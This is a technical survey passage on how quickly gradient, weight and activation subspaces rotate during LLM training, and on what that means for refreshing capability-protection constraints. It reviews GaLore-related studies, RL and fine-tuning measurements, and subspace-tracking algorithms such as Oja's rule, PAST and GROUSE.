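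GaLore needs a subspace that contains much of the current gradient, but it doesn't have to be the same subspace each time. In Pythia-1B, 128 directions captured 67 to 73 percent of the gradient's energy throughout training. The few strong directions account for much of that energy, and the tail directions are so similar in strength that swapping one for another changes little. The tail directions are still useful as a group. Fewer than 64 directions were reproducible, but in a single run at each rank, GaLore's perplexity was 27.9 with 128 directions and 29.8 with 64.

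A completely random subspace would usually miss the strong directions. One with 128 of 2,048 dimensions would capture only about 6 percent of the gradient's energy on average. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for training. According to Thomas, *Geometrically Principled Randomized Optimization for Efficient LLM Training* (2025) found random projections at least as good as GaLore's, but *GaLore 2* (2025) found that purely random projections made training worse.

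The length of training may explain part of the conflict. Zmushko, Beznosikov and colleagues (2024), in *FRUGAL*, compared leading directions with random ones on a 130-million-parameter model. After 4,000 steps, the leading directions gave a perplexity of 39.75 and the random ones 42.31. By 200,000 steps, the random directions were ahead, at 20.01 against 21.11. Zmushko and colleagues suggest that random projections do better in the end because they let training explore more of the weight space.

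Each refresh also leaves Adam's running averages out of step with the new basis, because GaLore stores them in the coordinates of the old one. Thomas compared ordinary GaLore with LDAdam, an optimizer that converts both averages to the new basis and later adds back the parts of the gradient that compression left out. On Pythia-1B, LDAdam reached a perplexity of 18.73, compared with 22.07 for ordinary GaLore. Capability-protection methods that run Adam on the full weights avoid this mismatch because they keep one pair of averages per weight, regardless of the protected basis.

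An optimizer can do well with a subspace that captures 70 percent of the gradient's energy, but that isn't enough for a capability constraint. If the protected subspace captures only that share of the reference gradient's energy, a projected step can still do up to 55 percent as much harm as the worst unprotected step of the same length.

### Reports that the subspace is stable

Several groups have reported that gradient subspaces barely change during pretraining. They used different measures, and none reported a same-step control.

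*Q-GaLore* (Zhang, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) calculated the cosine similarity between successive projection matrices every 250 steps in a 130-million-parameter LLaMA model. In some layers the similarity rose close to 1 early in training and stayed there. Other layers settled only for a while, and some kept changing to the end. When a layer's similarity stays above a threshold such as 40 percent, the method doubles the interval between refreshes of that layer's projection matrix. The method matched GaLore's performance with 36 percent as many decompositions.

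The stable layers in *Q-GaLore* are evidence against the idea that every layer's subspace changes substantially at each refresh. Thomas objects that comparing singular vectors directly confuses arbitrary sign flips with rotation. The objection is correct, but sign flips make a subspace look less stable than it is, so they can't explain a similarity close to 1.

Zmushko and colleagues examined all the principal angles for one attention matrix in a 60-million-parameter model. Even for gradients 1,000 steps apart, 57 of the cosines exceeded 0.9, while random subspaces had none that high. Thomas replies that the remaining angles could still make the chordal distance large. But if the subspaces had 128 dimensions, as in GaLore's experiments at this model size, 57 cosines above 0.9 would keep the distance below 78 percent of the maximum. Many directions lasted for 1,000 steps, and the others may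 have moved or may never have been reproducible.

*Breaking the Frozen Subspace* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the strongest wording, arguing that the leading subspace "stops changing" during pretraining. The paper measures the overlap between subspaces 200 steps apart in a 60-million-parameter LLaMA model, using the mean squared cosine, which equals k*/r. The overlap was low at first, then rose and settled mostly between 0.4 and 0.7, depending on the layer type. Random subspaces in this model would have an overlap of about 0.25.

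Noise could explain why the overlap is only 0.7, even if the subspace is frozen. Zhang, Yin and colleagues used about 260,000 tokens per batch, as many as 64 of Thomas's batches. With that much data, Thomas's same-step distance for Pythia-160M was about 0.55 of the maximum, which corresponds to an overlap between 0.5 and 0.7. If the smaller LLaMA model behaves similarly, two estimates of a motionless subspace would overlap about as much as the ones Zhang, Yin and colleagues compared.

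The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, because the underlying gradient structure may move slowly late in pretraining while individual estimates of it remain unreliable. Thomas found less same-step disagreement at early checkpoints than at later ones, so the low overlap early in training is harder to attribute to noise and probably reflects some real rotation.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues also tried to reduce the overlap by sampling directions with probabilities proportional to their singular values, instead of always taking the strongest 128. This improved perplexity from 31.50 to 30.47 in the 60-million-parameter model and from 15.47 to 15.36 at 1.1 billion parameters. The gain suggests that GaLore's usual subspaces repeat enough to hurt training slightly, which would be unlikely if each refresh drew an unrelated set.

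A tracking algorithm can also make a subspace look stable. *SubTrack your Grad* (Rajabi, Nonta and Rambhatla, 2025) changes its subspace estimate in only one direction at each update, so part of the smoothness comes from the method itself.

### What carries over to capability protection

Sun and colleagues protect the span of two averaged reference gradients. Each gradient is a single vector covering all the trainable weights, whereas GaLore's subspace holds the 128 leading directions of one matrix, so Thomas's percentages do not apply to Sun and colleagues' method.

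Averaging should also help a reference gradient much more. A mean gradient is well defined without a spectral gap, and its estimation error over N independent examples shrinks as N^(−1/2). In the example at the start of this section, where the error is as long as the gradient, a single estimate captures 50 percent of the true gradient's energy. Four times as much data would raise this to 80 percent, and sixteen times as much to 94 percent.

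The span of two gradients is less reliable when they are nearly parallel, because the Gram-Schmidt procedure keeps only a small remainder of the second one. At an angle of 10 degrees, the remainder has 17 percent of the second gradient's length. Scaling this remainder to length one magnifies its error almost sixfold, so the second protected direction could be mostly noise even when both gradients are fairly accurate.

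Methods that keep the leading directions of a data-dependent matrix are closer to Thomas's case. These include Springer and colleagues' method, which estimated safety Fisher matrices from 100 answers, and methods that use activation subspaces with a cutoff. GCPO's directions come from the weights alone, so they have no sampling noise, though a small gap would still make them sensitive to changes in the weights.

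### Running the control on reference gradients

A developer can separate noise from rotation by adapting Thomas's control:

1. Save the model at two training steps, t and t + K, where K is the proposed refresh interval. Turn off dropout, which would add randomness of its own.
2. Draw two sets of examples, A and B, from each reference source, with no example in both. Make each set as large as the one the method uses at a refresh.
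3. At step t, compute every reference gradient on A and again on B. For each reference source, record the cosine between the two versions as cₜ. Do the same at step t + K.
4. Compare the gradient from A at step t with the gradient from B at step t + K, and record their cosine as c. Using the same examples at both steps would give the two estimates similar errors and hide some of the noise.
5. Build the protected bases with the method's own procedure and compare them in the same way, using principal angles and energy captured. This shows whether Gram-Schmidt has magnified the errors.
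6. Repeat everything with several random splits and with larger sets. Noise should shrink as the sets grow, while real rotation should remain.

The cosines also give an estimate of the true rotation. If the errors are independent and nearly perpendicular to the gradients, the true gradient turned by an angle φ with

cos φ ≈ c / √(cₜ cₜ₊ₖ)

Suppose both same-step cosines are 0.64 and the cosine across time is 0.60. The formula then gives cos φ = 0.94, a real rotation of about 20 degrees, even though the estimates are 50 degrees apart at the same step and 53 degrees apart across time. Substantial rotation can therefore occur even when the gap between the two measurements is small, and the same caution applies to Thomas's 0.725 and 0.742.

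A method with a fixed reference set needs a slightly different test. If it computes each gradient on the entire set, the gradient of the loss on those examples has no sampling error, so the developer can compare gradients from different times directly. Disagreement between reference sets then falls under the mismatch term in Ma and colleagues' analysis, which refreshing on the same examples cannot reduce.

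The control can also show whether to use computation for refreshing or for more data. In the example above, a single gradient estimate from step t captures 64 percent of the true gradient's energy at that step and 56 percent at step t + K. The table shows the most harm a projected step could do at step t + K, as a share of the harm from the worst unprotected step of the same length.

| Data per estimate | Estimate from step t | Fresh estimate at step t + K |
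|---|---|---|
| Original amount | 66% | 60% |
| Four times as much | 48% | 35% |

Here, an old estimate of the capability directions from four times as much data protects the capabilities better than a new estimate from the original amount of data. Re-estimating the directions helps more once the estimates are accurate, because rotation then accounts for more of the remaining error.

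## How fast the directions rotate during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Thomas measured noise in models training on ordinary text. Post-training usually has smaller learning rates and shorter runs, which should slow rotation. But its data are narrower, so successive updates may push the weights in the same direction for longer. Several groups have tracked directions during fine-tuning or RL, but they tracked different objects, and most did not estimate a noise floor.

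The idea that training mostly follows a few stable directions comes from work on small image classifiers. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found that soon after training starts, most of the gradient lies in the span of a few leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, about as many as there are classes, and that this span then changes little for long stretches. In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) accepted the overlap but disputed its importance. When they kept only the part of each update inside this subspace, the loss stopped falling. When they removed that part, training went about as well as before. Blocking updates in a stable, high-curvature subspace may therefore barely slow learning, but the weights keep moving in other directions, and that movement can still rotate a reference gradient.

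### Training gradients over fifty steps

Ouyang, Li and colleagues (*Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization*, 2026) recorded the full gradient of an attention matrix in the middle of Llama-3-8B at each of 50 steps of fine-tuning on math problems. They compared the subspace spanned by the gradient's top eight singular directions between every pair of steps. The subspaces were similar among early steps, but many pairs that included a later step overlapped much less. The subspaces also varied in five other attention matrices from the first, middle and last layers.

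Eight directions should be easier to reproduce than GaLore's 128, because the strongest directions stand out from the rest. But each gradient came from one training batch, and Ouyang and colleagues report no comparison between two batches at the same step. As a model learns a task, the part of the gradient that all examples share tends to shrink while the differences between batches remain, so either noise alone or slow rotation of the subspace could explain lower overlap among later steps. Comparing steps 49 and 50 would help distinguish the two explanations, because those steps would still be similar under slow rotation but not if noise dominated.

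They also tested how the refresh interval affects Fira, an optimizer that works like GaLore but also applies the part of the gradient outside the subspace, after rescaling it. The accuracies are averages over six math tests.

| Steps between refreshes | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 65.21% | 30 minutes |
| 150 | 65.78% | 35 minutes |
| 100 | 66.21% | 39 minutes |
| 50 | 67.35% | 47 minutes |

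Refreshing four times as often raised accuracy by 2.14 points and training time by 57 percent. The accuracy gain could come from exploring more of the weight space rather than from drift, because each refresh uses a new batch and gives the optimizer new directions even if the underlying gradient has not moved. A capability constraint does not benefit in this way, because if the reference gradient has not moved, a refresh only replaces one sampling error with another.

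### Updates in reinforcement learning

RL appears much steadier when measured by the total change in the weights. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) subtracted the original weights from the RL-trained ones and decomposed the difference for each matrix. They kept only the largest component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, rescaled it to the norm of the full change and added it to the original weights. On average, the resulting models reached 99.17 percent of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning tests. Models trained with SFT or distillation, which teaches a model to imitate another model's outputs, needed many more components.

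They then followed u₁, the output direction of the strongest piece, from checkpoint to checkpoint. It moved along a smooth, nearly straight path, and a linear fit from u₁ to the model's accuracy had an average R² of 0.914, where 1 is a perfect fit. The direction could still have moved a long way along this path. The fit alone is also weak evidence. The vector has thousands of entries and a run has far fewer checkpoints, so a linear model can match the accuracies closely even if the path is irregular. A forecasting test by Cai and colleagues (2025) is more convincing. They predicted later states of the strongest piece from early checkpoints with an average error below 5 percent. The pattern was clearest in the feed-forward layers in the middle and upper parts of the network. Some other parts, often in attention, changed direction frequently.

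Even when the path is smooth, individual steps can be nearly perpendicular to each other. Suppose each of 1,000 updates has a shared part of length 0.1 and a random part of length 1 that is perpendicular to the shared part and to every other random part. Any two updates are about 89 degrees apart. But the shared parts add up faster than the random parts, so the total after 500 steps is about 17 degrees from the total after 1,000.

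Part of this agreement is automatic, because the total update at a later step includes the total at an earlier one. Even if the updates at different steps had no shared part, the totals at steps 500 and 1,000 would be only 45 degrees apart, and those at steps 900 and 1,000 only 18. Researchers who compare total updates should therefore use a random walk as the baseline instead of the usual 90 degrees between unrelated vectors, which would make even a random walk look stable.

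Yang and colleagues developed GCPO, a method that blocks updates along the leading singular directions of the starting weights. They also ran ordinary GRPO for up to 300 steps and calculated, at each step, the share of the realized update's energy that involved the eight leading input or output directions of each matrix. That share averaged 6.2 percent for Qwen3-8B and 2.3 percent for GLM4-9B.

These shares are small but well above chance. For a d-by-d matrix with k protected directions on each side, a random update would have an expected overlap of

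1 − (1 − k/d)²

With d = 4,096 and k = 8, this is 0.4 percent. The measured averages are about 16 and 6 times as high, though short spikes may have raised them. The spikes occurred mainly in the middle and upper layers, and validation accuracy often declined after they began.

Yang and colleagues tested whether overlap caused harm by rescaling the overlapping part of the update at step 150 of a tool-use run, while keeping the length of each layer's total update fixed. Increasing the overlap lowered accuracy, and removing it raised accuracy above the original 56.89 percent. Adding a component in a random subspace did less damage than increasing the overlap. The same trend appeared in further runs on math and code. This is good evidence that the leading directions matter, although the tests were small, with 68 tool-use examples, 50 math problems and 17 coding problems. GRPO had a learning rate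 ten times that of the competing RL methods, so the spikes may be less common in runs with lower learning rates.

Overlap with the leading directions does not measure rotation. Those directions stay fixed during the measurement, and two updates that each have 5 percent of their energy in them can still be perpendicular to each other.

### Singular directions of the weights

The same distinction applies to the singular-subspace drift described in *SDC-LoRA* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Some versions of LoRA start in the weakest singular directions of the pretrained weights so that early updates avoid the stronger ones. *SDC-LoRA* reports that the updates gradually shift during fine-tuning toward the leading directions of the original weights, which stay fixed. This is a reason to enforce a constraint at every step instead of relying on a good starting point, but it is not evidence that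 the constraint needs to be re-estimated.

Zhu and colleagues found that the leading directions rotate very little in reinforcement learning and more in supervised fine-tuning. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning mainly strengthens the largest singular values and turns the leading singular vectors toward the new task. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) reports that a new task can largely reuse the leading components of the pretrained weights, while the weaker components need more adaptation.

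*Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) reports a much higher figure. After LoRA fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B, about 96 percent of the input singular directions in three feed-forward matrices had no close match (a cosine of at least 0.9) among the original ones. But these matrices have 4,864 inputs and only 896 outputs, so at least 3,968 directions in a full basis, or 82 percent, have a singular value of zero. Any set of perpendicular vectors that spans this part of the space is equally valid, so most of the mismatched directions had no definite orientation even before fine-tuning.

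*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) describes a LoRA method for safety alignment that starts with safety-related output directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler features. Between the start and end of training, these directions turned by 41 degrees in Gemma-2-2B, 44 in Llama-3.1-8B and 54 in Gemma-2-9B. They are trainable parts of the safety update, so the angles measure only how far alignment moved them. Directions that support other abilities may have turned more or less.

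In a second set of runs, an added loss discouraged the directions from turning. All three angles in that set are a quarter of those in the first set to the last reported digit (10.19, 11.04 and 13.42 degrees), and so are the three corresponding subspace distances. Independent measurements would be very unlikely to produce such an exact ratio, so the angles need some caution.

### Activations

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, measured how RL changes a model's activations. They ran the original model and the model in training on the same text and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then calculated the share of the difference's energy that lay in the leading tenth of the original model's activation directions. They call this share principal-subspace intrusion, and it would be 10 percent for a random change.

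Intrusion stayed well below 10 percent in stable runs. In runs that later collapsed, it became volatile before the score visibly fell, then kept rising as performance got worse. Cai and colleagues (2026) use this pattern as an early warning in a method for stabilizing long runs.

Intrusion is measured as a share of the change in activations, so it can be low even when the activations have moved a lot. Low intrusion could also cause a problem for activation constraints like that of Niu and colleagues, which leave each layer free to change its response to input directions in which the reference inputs are weak. If RL mainly adds activity along weak directions, later layers receive more input in the directions that the constraint does not cover. This is only a possibility, because Cai and colleagues (2026) measured intrusion on text that the model wrote for its RL task, and reference inputs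 may behave differently.

In the same paper, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that one direction can produce most of an improvement without being the only direction that could, which weakens one interpretation of the rank-1 result. They froze a model and trained a single vector for each chosen layer, which they added to the layer's activations. On most tasks, these vectors reproduced more than 85 percent of the gain from RL. They then trained further sets of vectors, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On science questions, the first set gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model an accuracy of 67.5 percent, and the eighth still gave 62.0 percent. The vectors were also broadly similar whether the RL-trained model had used LoRA or full fine-tuning, even though the weight changes differed substantially, so stability in activation space doesn't guarantee stability in weight space.

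Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *The Stable Recovery Manifold*, measured the angle of rotation over a long run, but in a small image classifier. They trained ResNet-18 on ten groups of image classes in sequence, with no protection against forgetting. Between the end of training on the first group and the end of training on the tenth, about 18,000 steps later, the leading subspace of the final layer's activations rotated by an average of 65 degrees. The share of activation energy inside the original 100-dimensional subspace fell from 93.6 to 56.9 percent.

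If the 65-degree average angle also refers to 100 directions out of 512, it is close to chance, since two random subspaces of that size have a mean principal angle of about 67 degrees. But a random subspace would capture only 20 percent of the energy, and 56.9 percent remained, so the strongest directions must have rotated much less than the average angle suggests.

The network also kept most of what it had learned as the directions rotated, but its old classifier no longer read those directions correctly. Accuracy on the first task fell from 77.0 to 9.4 percent, while a newly trained final classifier recovered an average of 69.6 percent across the checkpoints. Trivedi and Melwani emphasize that about eight dimensions were enough for this recovery throughout training. This stability is partly a result of the method, because a linear classifier for ten classes has a weight matrix of rank ten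 at most. A stable number of dimensions also does not show whether their orientation was stable.

*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) compares LoRA with a separate trainable memory and reports that lower activation drift on general inputs did not imply better retention of learned tasks.

### The closest measurements to a reference gradient

Zhang, Wei and Sun (2025), in *Dynamic Orthogonal Continual Fine-tuning for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgettings*, came closest to measuring the rotation of a reference gradient. They fine-tuned Llama-2 on a sequence of text classification tasks, such as sorting news articles and rating reviews. For randomly chosen examples, they compared the gradient of the loss at each step with the gradient on the same example at the first step. The similarity fell until the early gradients no longer represented the current ones. The average of all gradients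 so far also represented the current ones poorly. The columns of LoRA's output matrix also drifted, but less than the gradients did.

Because the example stayed the same, differences between batches cannot explain the fall, so the direction of each example's gradient did change. But a capability constraint typically uses the average gradient over many examples, which can be much steadier than the individual gradients.

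Suppose each example's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 7, with all the individual parts perpendicular to one another and to the shared part. If training keeps the shared part but replaces every individual part with a new perpendicular one, each example's gradient turns by 89 degrees. The average over 200 examples turns by only 37 degrees, because the individual parts mostly cancel. Zhang, Wei and Sun show that gradients on fixed examples can become outdated, but their result doesn't show how quickly the average gradient over a reference set does.

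*SafeAnchor* covers a longer run and averages over more data, and its mean cosine between the first and last safety subspaces was 0.82. Each stage had 5,000 training examples, three epochs and a batch size of 16, or about 940 steps, and each new estimate of the safety subspace used 500 examples. The high cosine is not clear evidence of slow rotation over a few thousand steps, because the method protected the subspace during training and penalized changes in the model's answers to safety prompts. An unprotected subspace might have rotated faster. The method also starts new LoRA matrices for each domain and defines its directions by their entries, so the cosines compare subspaces in coordinates that have changed.

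No one appears to have published a measurement of how quickly the subspace of averaged reference gradients rotates over hundreds or thousands of alignment steps. Sun and colleagues give a reason to refresh their directions but don't report a rate of rotation. Ma and colleagues' measurement on Mistral-7B confirms that staleness occurs, but it comes from a single step, so it can't show how staleness grows.

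The table sorts the main measurements by what each group tracked. Where the number of steps is unclear, the table gives the length of the comparison in other terms. A same-step control is unnecessary when the tracked object comes directly from the weights or from a fixed example.

| Object | Source | Model and training | Steps | Measure | Result | Same-step noise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
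| Training gradient | Ouyang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, math fine-tuning | 50 | Similarity of top-8 subspaces | Lower for many later steps | None reported |
| Total weight change | Cai and colleagues (2025) | Several language models, RL | Whole run | Accuracy with only the strongest piece | 99.17% of full accuracy | Unnecessary |
| Single weight update | Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and GLM4-9B, RL | Up to 300 | Energy involving the original top-8 directions | 6.2% and 2.3%, with spikes | Random baseline only |
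| LoRA update | Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, math and code | Whole run | Energy in the original leading directions | Rose during training | Unnecessary |
| Adapter output directions | *Interpretable Safety Alignment* | Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, safety training | Whole run | Angle from start to end | 41° to 54° | Unnecessary |
| Change in activations | Cai and colleagues (2026) | Language models, RL | Whole run | Energy in the original top 10% of directions | Well below 10% when stable; rose before collapse | Random baseline only |
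| Activation subspace | Trivedi and Melwani | ResNet-18, ten image tasks | About 18,000 | Mean principal angle | 65° | None reported |
| Gradient on one fixed example | Zhang, Wei and Sun | Llama-2, text classification | Several tasks | Cosine with first-step gradient | Fell during training | Unnecessary |
| Safety subspace | *SafeAnchor* | Llama-2-7B-Chat, three domains | About 940 per domain | Mean cosine, first to last | 0.82 | Random baseline only |

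### Why steady updates can still turn a reference gradient

A constraint can go stale during RL despite the rank-1 result. A total weight change d adds approximately Hd to the starting reference gradient r₀, where H is the Hessian of the reference loss. Updates that keep pointing the same way produce a larger d than erratic updates of the same length, so they can turn the reference gradient more.

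For example, suppose every step has length 1, and a displacement of length 1 adds a perpendicular vector one-thousandth as long as r₀ to the gradient. After 1,000 steps in the same direction, the added vector is as long as r₀, so the gradient has turned by 45 degrees and the old direction captures half of its squared length. If the steps point in random directions, the net displacement is about 32. The gradient turns by 1.8 degrees, and the old direction captures 99.9 percent of its squared length.

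The amount of rotation also depends on the size of the updates. Cai and colleagues (2025) found that SFT and distillation changed the weights roughly 10 to 100 times as much as RL did. If the curvature along the path were the same, RL would turn the reference gradient by only about 0.6 to 6 degrees when SFT turned it by 45 degrees. A constraint might therefore become outdated much more slowly in RL than in SFT, even though RL updates accumulate along such a steady path. This prediction needs testing because the curvature may well differ between the two.

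If d grows along a nearly straight line and the curvature stays roughly constant, the reference gradient also follows a nearly straight line. We could then predict its later direction from a few early estimates, provided they differ by more than the sampling noise.

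## What subspace-tracking algorithms do and what they assume

Subspace-tracking algorithms follow a changing low-dimensional subspace through noisy data. They update their estimate with each new vector instead of recomputing it from scratch. Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. For example, a radar receiver with many antennas records a vector at each moment, with one number per antenna. A few distant sources produce most of the signal, so the vectors lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, which turns as the sources move.

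Balzano, Chi and Lu (2018), in *Streaming PCA and Subspace Tracking*, review these algorithms and describe each vector by the model

x = Ua + σε

Here U is an orthonormal basis of the true subspace, with d rows (one per antenna) and k columns (one per source). The vector a holds the strengths of the sources at that moment, ε is random noise with variance 1 in every coordinate, and σ sets the noise level.

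With a fixed subspace, an engineer could collect many vectors, compute their covariance matrix and take its k leading eigenvectors. But that matrix has d² entries, and if the subspace moves, its eigenvectors describe an average over the whole recording. A tracker reads each vector once, stores roughly dk numbers and lets old data fade. Many trackers approximate the leading eigenvectors of a weighted matrix that changes at every step:

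C ← λC + xxᵀ

The forgetting factor λ, which is slightly below 1, gives a vector that arrived j steps ago a weight of λʲ. These weights add up to 1/(1 − λ), so with λ = 0.98 the tracker has an effective memory of about 50 vectors.

### Oja's rule, PAST and GROUSE

Let U now be the current estimate of the basis. A new vector x has coordinates w = Uᵀx in the estimated subspace, and the residual r = x − Uw is the part of x outside that subspace. All three algorithms tilt the subspace toward the residual, but they set the size of the tilt differently.

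Oja's rule, from 1982, uses a step size η:

U ← Π(U + ηxwᵀ)

The operator Π makes the columns perpendicular and of length one again. A larger η follows changes faster but also reacts more to noise.

PAST (projection approximation subspace tracking) replaces the hand-chosen step size with a least-squares calculation. At each step it looks for the U that minimizes

Σ λⁿ⁻ˡ ‖xₗ − Uwₗ‖²

where n is the current step, the sum runs over all vectors so far, and each wₗ keeps the value it had when xₗ arrived. The solution has a simple update:

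U ← U + r(Rw)ᵀ

R is the inverse of the k-by-k matrix Σ λⁿ⁻ˡwₗwₗᵀ. R is small along directions where the tracker has already processed a lot of data, so a new residual changes the estimate only a little there. The forgetting factor λ keeps R from shrinking to zero. PAST does not keep the columns of U orthonormal, so a developer would have to orthonormalize them before using them in a projection.

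Balzano, Nowak and Recht (2010), in *Online Identification and Tracking of Subspaces from Highly Incomplete Information*, introduced GROUSE, which works on the Grassmannian, the space of all subspaces of a given dimension. Each point in this space is a whole subspace, so the choice of basis doesn't matter. GROUSE measures the squared distance from x to the subspace and takes a step downhill. The gradient of that distance is −2rwᵀ, a matrix of rank one, so the step is a single rotation. If p = Uw is the part of x inside the subspace, GROUSE turns the direction of p toward r by the angle θ = η‖r‖‖p‖ and leaves the rest of the subspace alone:

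U ← U + [(cos θ − 1) p/‖p‖ + sin θ r/‖r‖] wᵀ/‖w‖

Suppose the current estimate in three dimensions is the plane of the first two axes, and x = (3, 4, 1) arrives. Its coordinates in the plane are w = (3, 4), so its projection p = (3, 4, 0) has length 5 and the residual r = (0, 0, 1) has length 1. With η = 0.02, the rotation angle is 0.02 × 1 × 5 = 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees. The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) rotates to (0.597, 0.796, 0.100), while the perpendicular direction in the plane, (−0.8, 0.6, 0), stays the same. The new basis vectors are (0.998, −0.002, 0.060) and (−0.002, 0.997, 0.080), which are still perpendicular and of length one.

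The vector x was 11.3 degrees above the old plane, so this step rotated the plane about halfway to it. Without a chosen step size, GROUSE can rotate the plane the full 11.3 degrees so that it contains x exactly. That is the best step when x has no noise, but a poor one otherwise, because the tracker copies all the noise into its estimate.

With the same step size, Oja's rule would turn the plane in the same direction by 3.8 degrees. PAST with λ = 0.98 would turn it by only about half a degree if earlier vectors had been about as strong as this one in both directions of the plane, because the new vector is weighed against a memory of 50 vectors. GROUSE can have a long memory too. For small angles, it moves the plane a fraction η‖p‖² of the way to each new vector, so its memory is about 1/(η‖p‖²) vectors. That is 2 vectors in the example, and would be 40 with η = 0.001. Balzano and colleagues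 (2018) report that Oja's rule and GROUSE follow the same error curve when the number of dimensions is very large and the step size shrinks in proportion.

PETRELS extends PAST to vectors with missing entries by solving a separate least-squares problem for each row of U. Missing entries are common in sensor networks, where instruments fail or sample only some locations, but a backward pass gives every entry of a gradient. *Subspace Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Wang, Eldar and Lu, 2018) classifies GROUSE and Oja's rule as first-order methods. PAST and PETRELS are closer to Newton's method, which uses curvature to choose its steps.

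### What the guarantees require

Most proofs about these algorithms assume a spectral gap, meaning that the k-th eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is clearly larger than the next one. In the model above, the gap is the power of the weakest source. For Oja's rule with k = 1, Balzano and colleagues (2018) cite an error bound proportional to

λ₁λ₂ / (λ₁ − λ₂)² × d log n / n

after n vectors, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues. If λ₁ is twice λ₂, the first factor is 2. If λ₁ is only 1 percent larger, it is about 10,000, and the tracker needs roughly 5,000 times as many vectors for the same bound. One percent is also about the gap at rank 128 in Thomas's gradient matrices, once the singular values are squared. Some newer results do without a gap, but they cannot promise to find one particular subspace when several fit the data equally well.

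The simplest convergence proofs also assume that the subspace is fixed. They let the step size shrink toward zero, for example as 1/n, so that the noise averages out, but a tracker with a vanishing step size eventually can't follow a moving subspace. Balzano and colleagues (2010) therefore use a constant step size for moving subspaces, although the error then never reaches zero, even if the subspace stops moving. *Provable Subspace Tracking from Missing Data and Matrix Completion* (2018) similarly points out that the guarantee for a block version of Oja's rule covers a single unknown subspace, not the detection or tracking of changes.

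In experiments, the algorithms track a moving subspace better than these proofs suggest. Balzano and colleagues (2018) tested six of them on a 10-dimensional subspace of a 200-dimensional space. When the subspace changed abruptly after 4,000 vectors, two algorithms that relied heavily on past data did poorly. When it rotated slowly at every step, the same two failed to converge, and the other four settled at a higher error than with a fixed subspace. None of the algorithms predicts how the subspace will move, so each step adds a little error that the tracker has not yet corrected.

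GROUSE also needs a limit on noise. The step size in *Global Convergence of a Grassmannian Gradient Descent Algorithm for Subspace Estimation* (Zhang and Balzano, 2015) depends on an upper bound for the ratio of noise to signal, which the user has to supply. Large outliers are a greater danger. GROUSE minimizes a squared distance, as *Online Robust Subspace Tracking from Partial Information* (He, Balzano and Lui, 2011) explains, and its rotation angle is proportional to both ‖r‖ and ‖p‖. In the example above, a vector ten times as long, (30, 40, 10), would give an angle 100 times as large, or 10 radians, which is more than a full turn.

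Robust trackers try to separate such outliers from the signal, but they assume more about how the subspace moves. *Recursive Robust PCA or Recursive Sparse Recovery in Large but Structured Noise* (2013) defines "slow subspace change" by three conditions: changes are far apart in time, each adds only a few new directions, and the signal along those directions starts weak and grows gradually. Narayanamurthy and Vaswani (2020), in *Fast Robust Subspace Tracking via PCA in Sparse Data-Dependent Noise*, make weaker assumptions, but their main result still requires a subspace that stays constant for a while and then changes, though a corollary covers small changes at every step. They focus on slow change because it is unclear how an algorithm could tell a sudden change of subspace from an outlier.

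Their analysis also shows how noise limits accuracy. For noise unrelated to the signal, let g be the noise's greatest power in any direction divided by the signal's power in its weakest direction. The error is the sine of the largest principal angle between the estimated and true subspaces. Their estimation step is guaranteed to reach a desired error only if that error is above 2.5g. When g is 0.1, the guaranteed bound on the angle stays above 14 degrees however much data the tracker has. The number of vectors it needs generally grows as the inverse square of the desired error.

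A reference gradient fits some of these assumptions. It changes continuously as the weights move, so sudden jumps should be rare unless the developer changes the reference data. Switching from SFT to DPO doesn't make it jump, because the weights are the same just before and after the switch, but it may turn at a different speed afterward. Nothing suggests that it stays constant for long stretches, which the main robust guarantee requires.

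The gap assumption is less safe if a developer gives the tracker several reference gradients of different lengths. Suppose two perpendicular gradients have lengths 10 and 1, and each estimate has an independent error half as long as the gradient itself. The longer gradient's errors then have length 5, so after w steps each direction of that noise has an average power of 25/w, compared with about 1 for the shorter gradient. Until the tracker has averaged about 25 steps, it would rank noise above the shorter gradient and might not protect the corresponding ability at all. Scaling each gradient to length one before tracking avoids this problem.

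### Noise, lag and the best window

A simple calculation shows why a tracker's memory can be neither very short nor very long. Suppose a single estimate has a random error of size σ relative to the true gradient, and the true direction turns by δ radians per step. (Here σ measures the whole error, not the noise in one coordinate.) A tracker averages the estimates from the last w steps. Independent errors shrink to σ/√w, but the oldest estimate is now out of date by about δw. Adding the two gives

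error(w) = σ/√w + δw

To find the best window, set the derivative to zero:

−σ/(2w^(3/2)) + δ = 0, so w = (σ/(2δ))^(2/3)

For σ = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, a rotation of about 0.06 degrees per step, this gives a window of 250^(2/3), or about 40 steps. The remaining error is about 0.12 (0.079 from noise and 0.040 from lag), compared with 0.50 for a single estimate. A projected step could do up to about 12 percent as much first-order harm as the worst unprotected step of the same length. Halving the window to 20 steps would raise the error only to 0.13, and doubling it to 80 would raise it only to 0.14.

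The formula is deliberately conservative because it applies the lag of the oldest member to the whole average, when the average lag is only about half as large. If the noise is perpendicular to the lag, the two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. With both refinements, the best window is about 80 steps instead of 40.

At the best window, the error is 3(σ²δ/4)^(1/3). Halving it would require the direction to rotate one-eighth as fast or the developer to use eight times as much data at every step.

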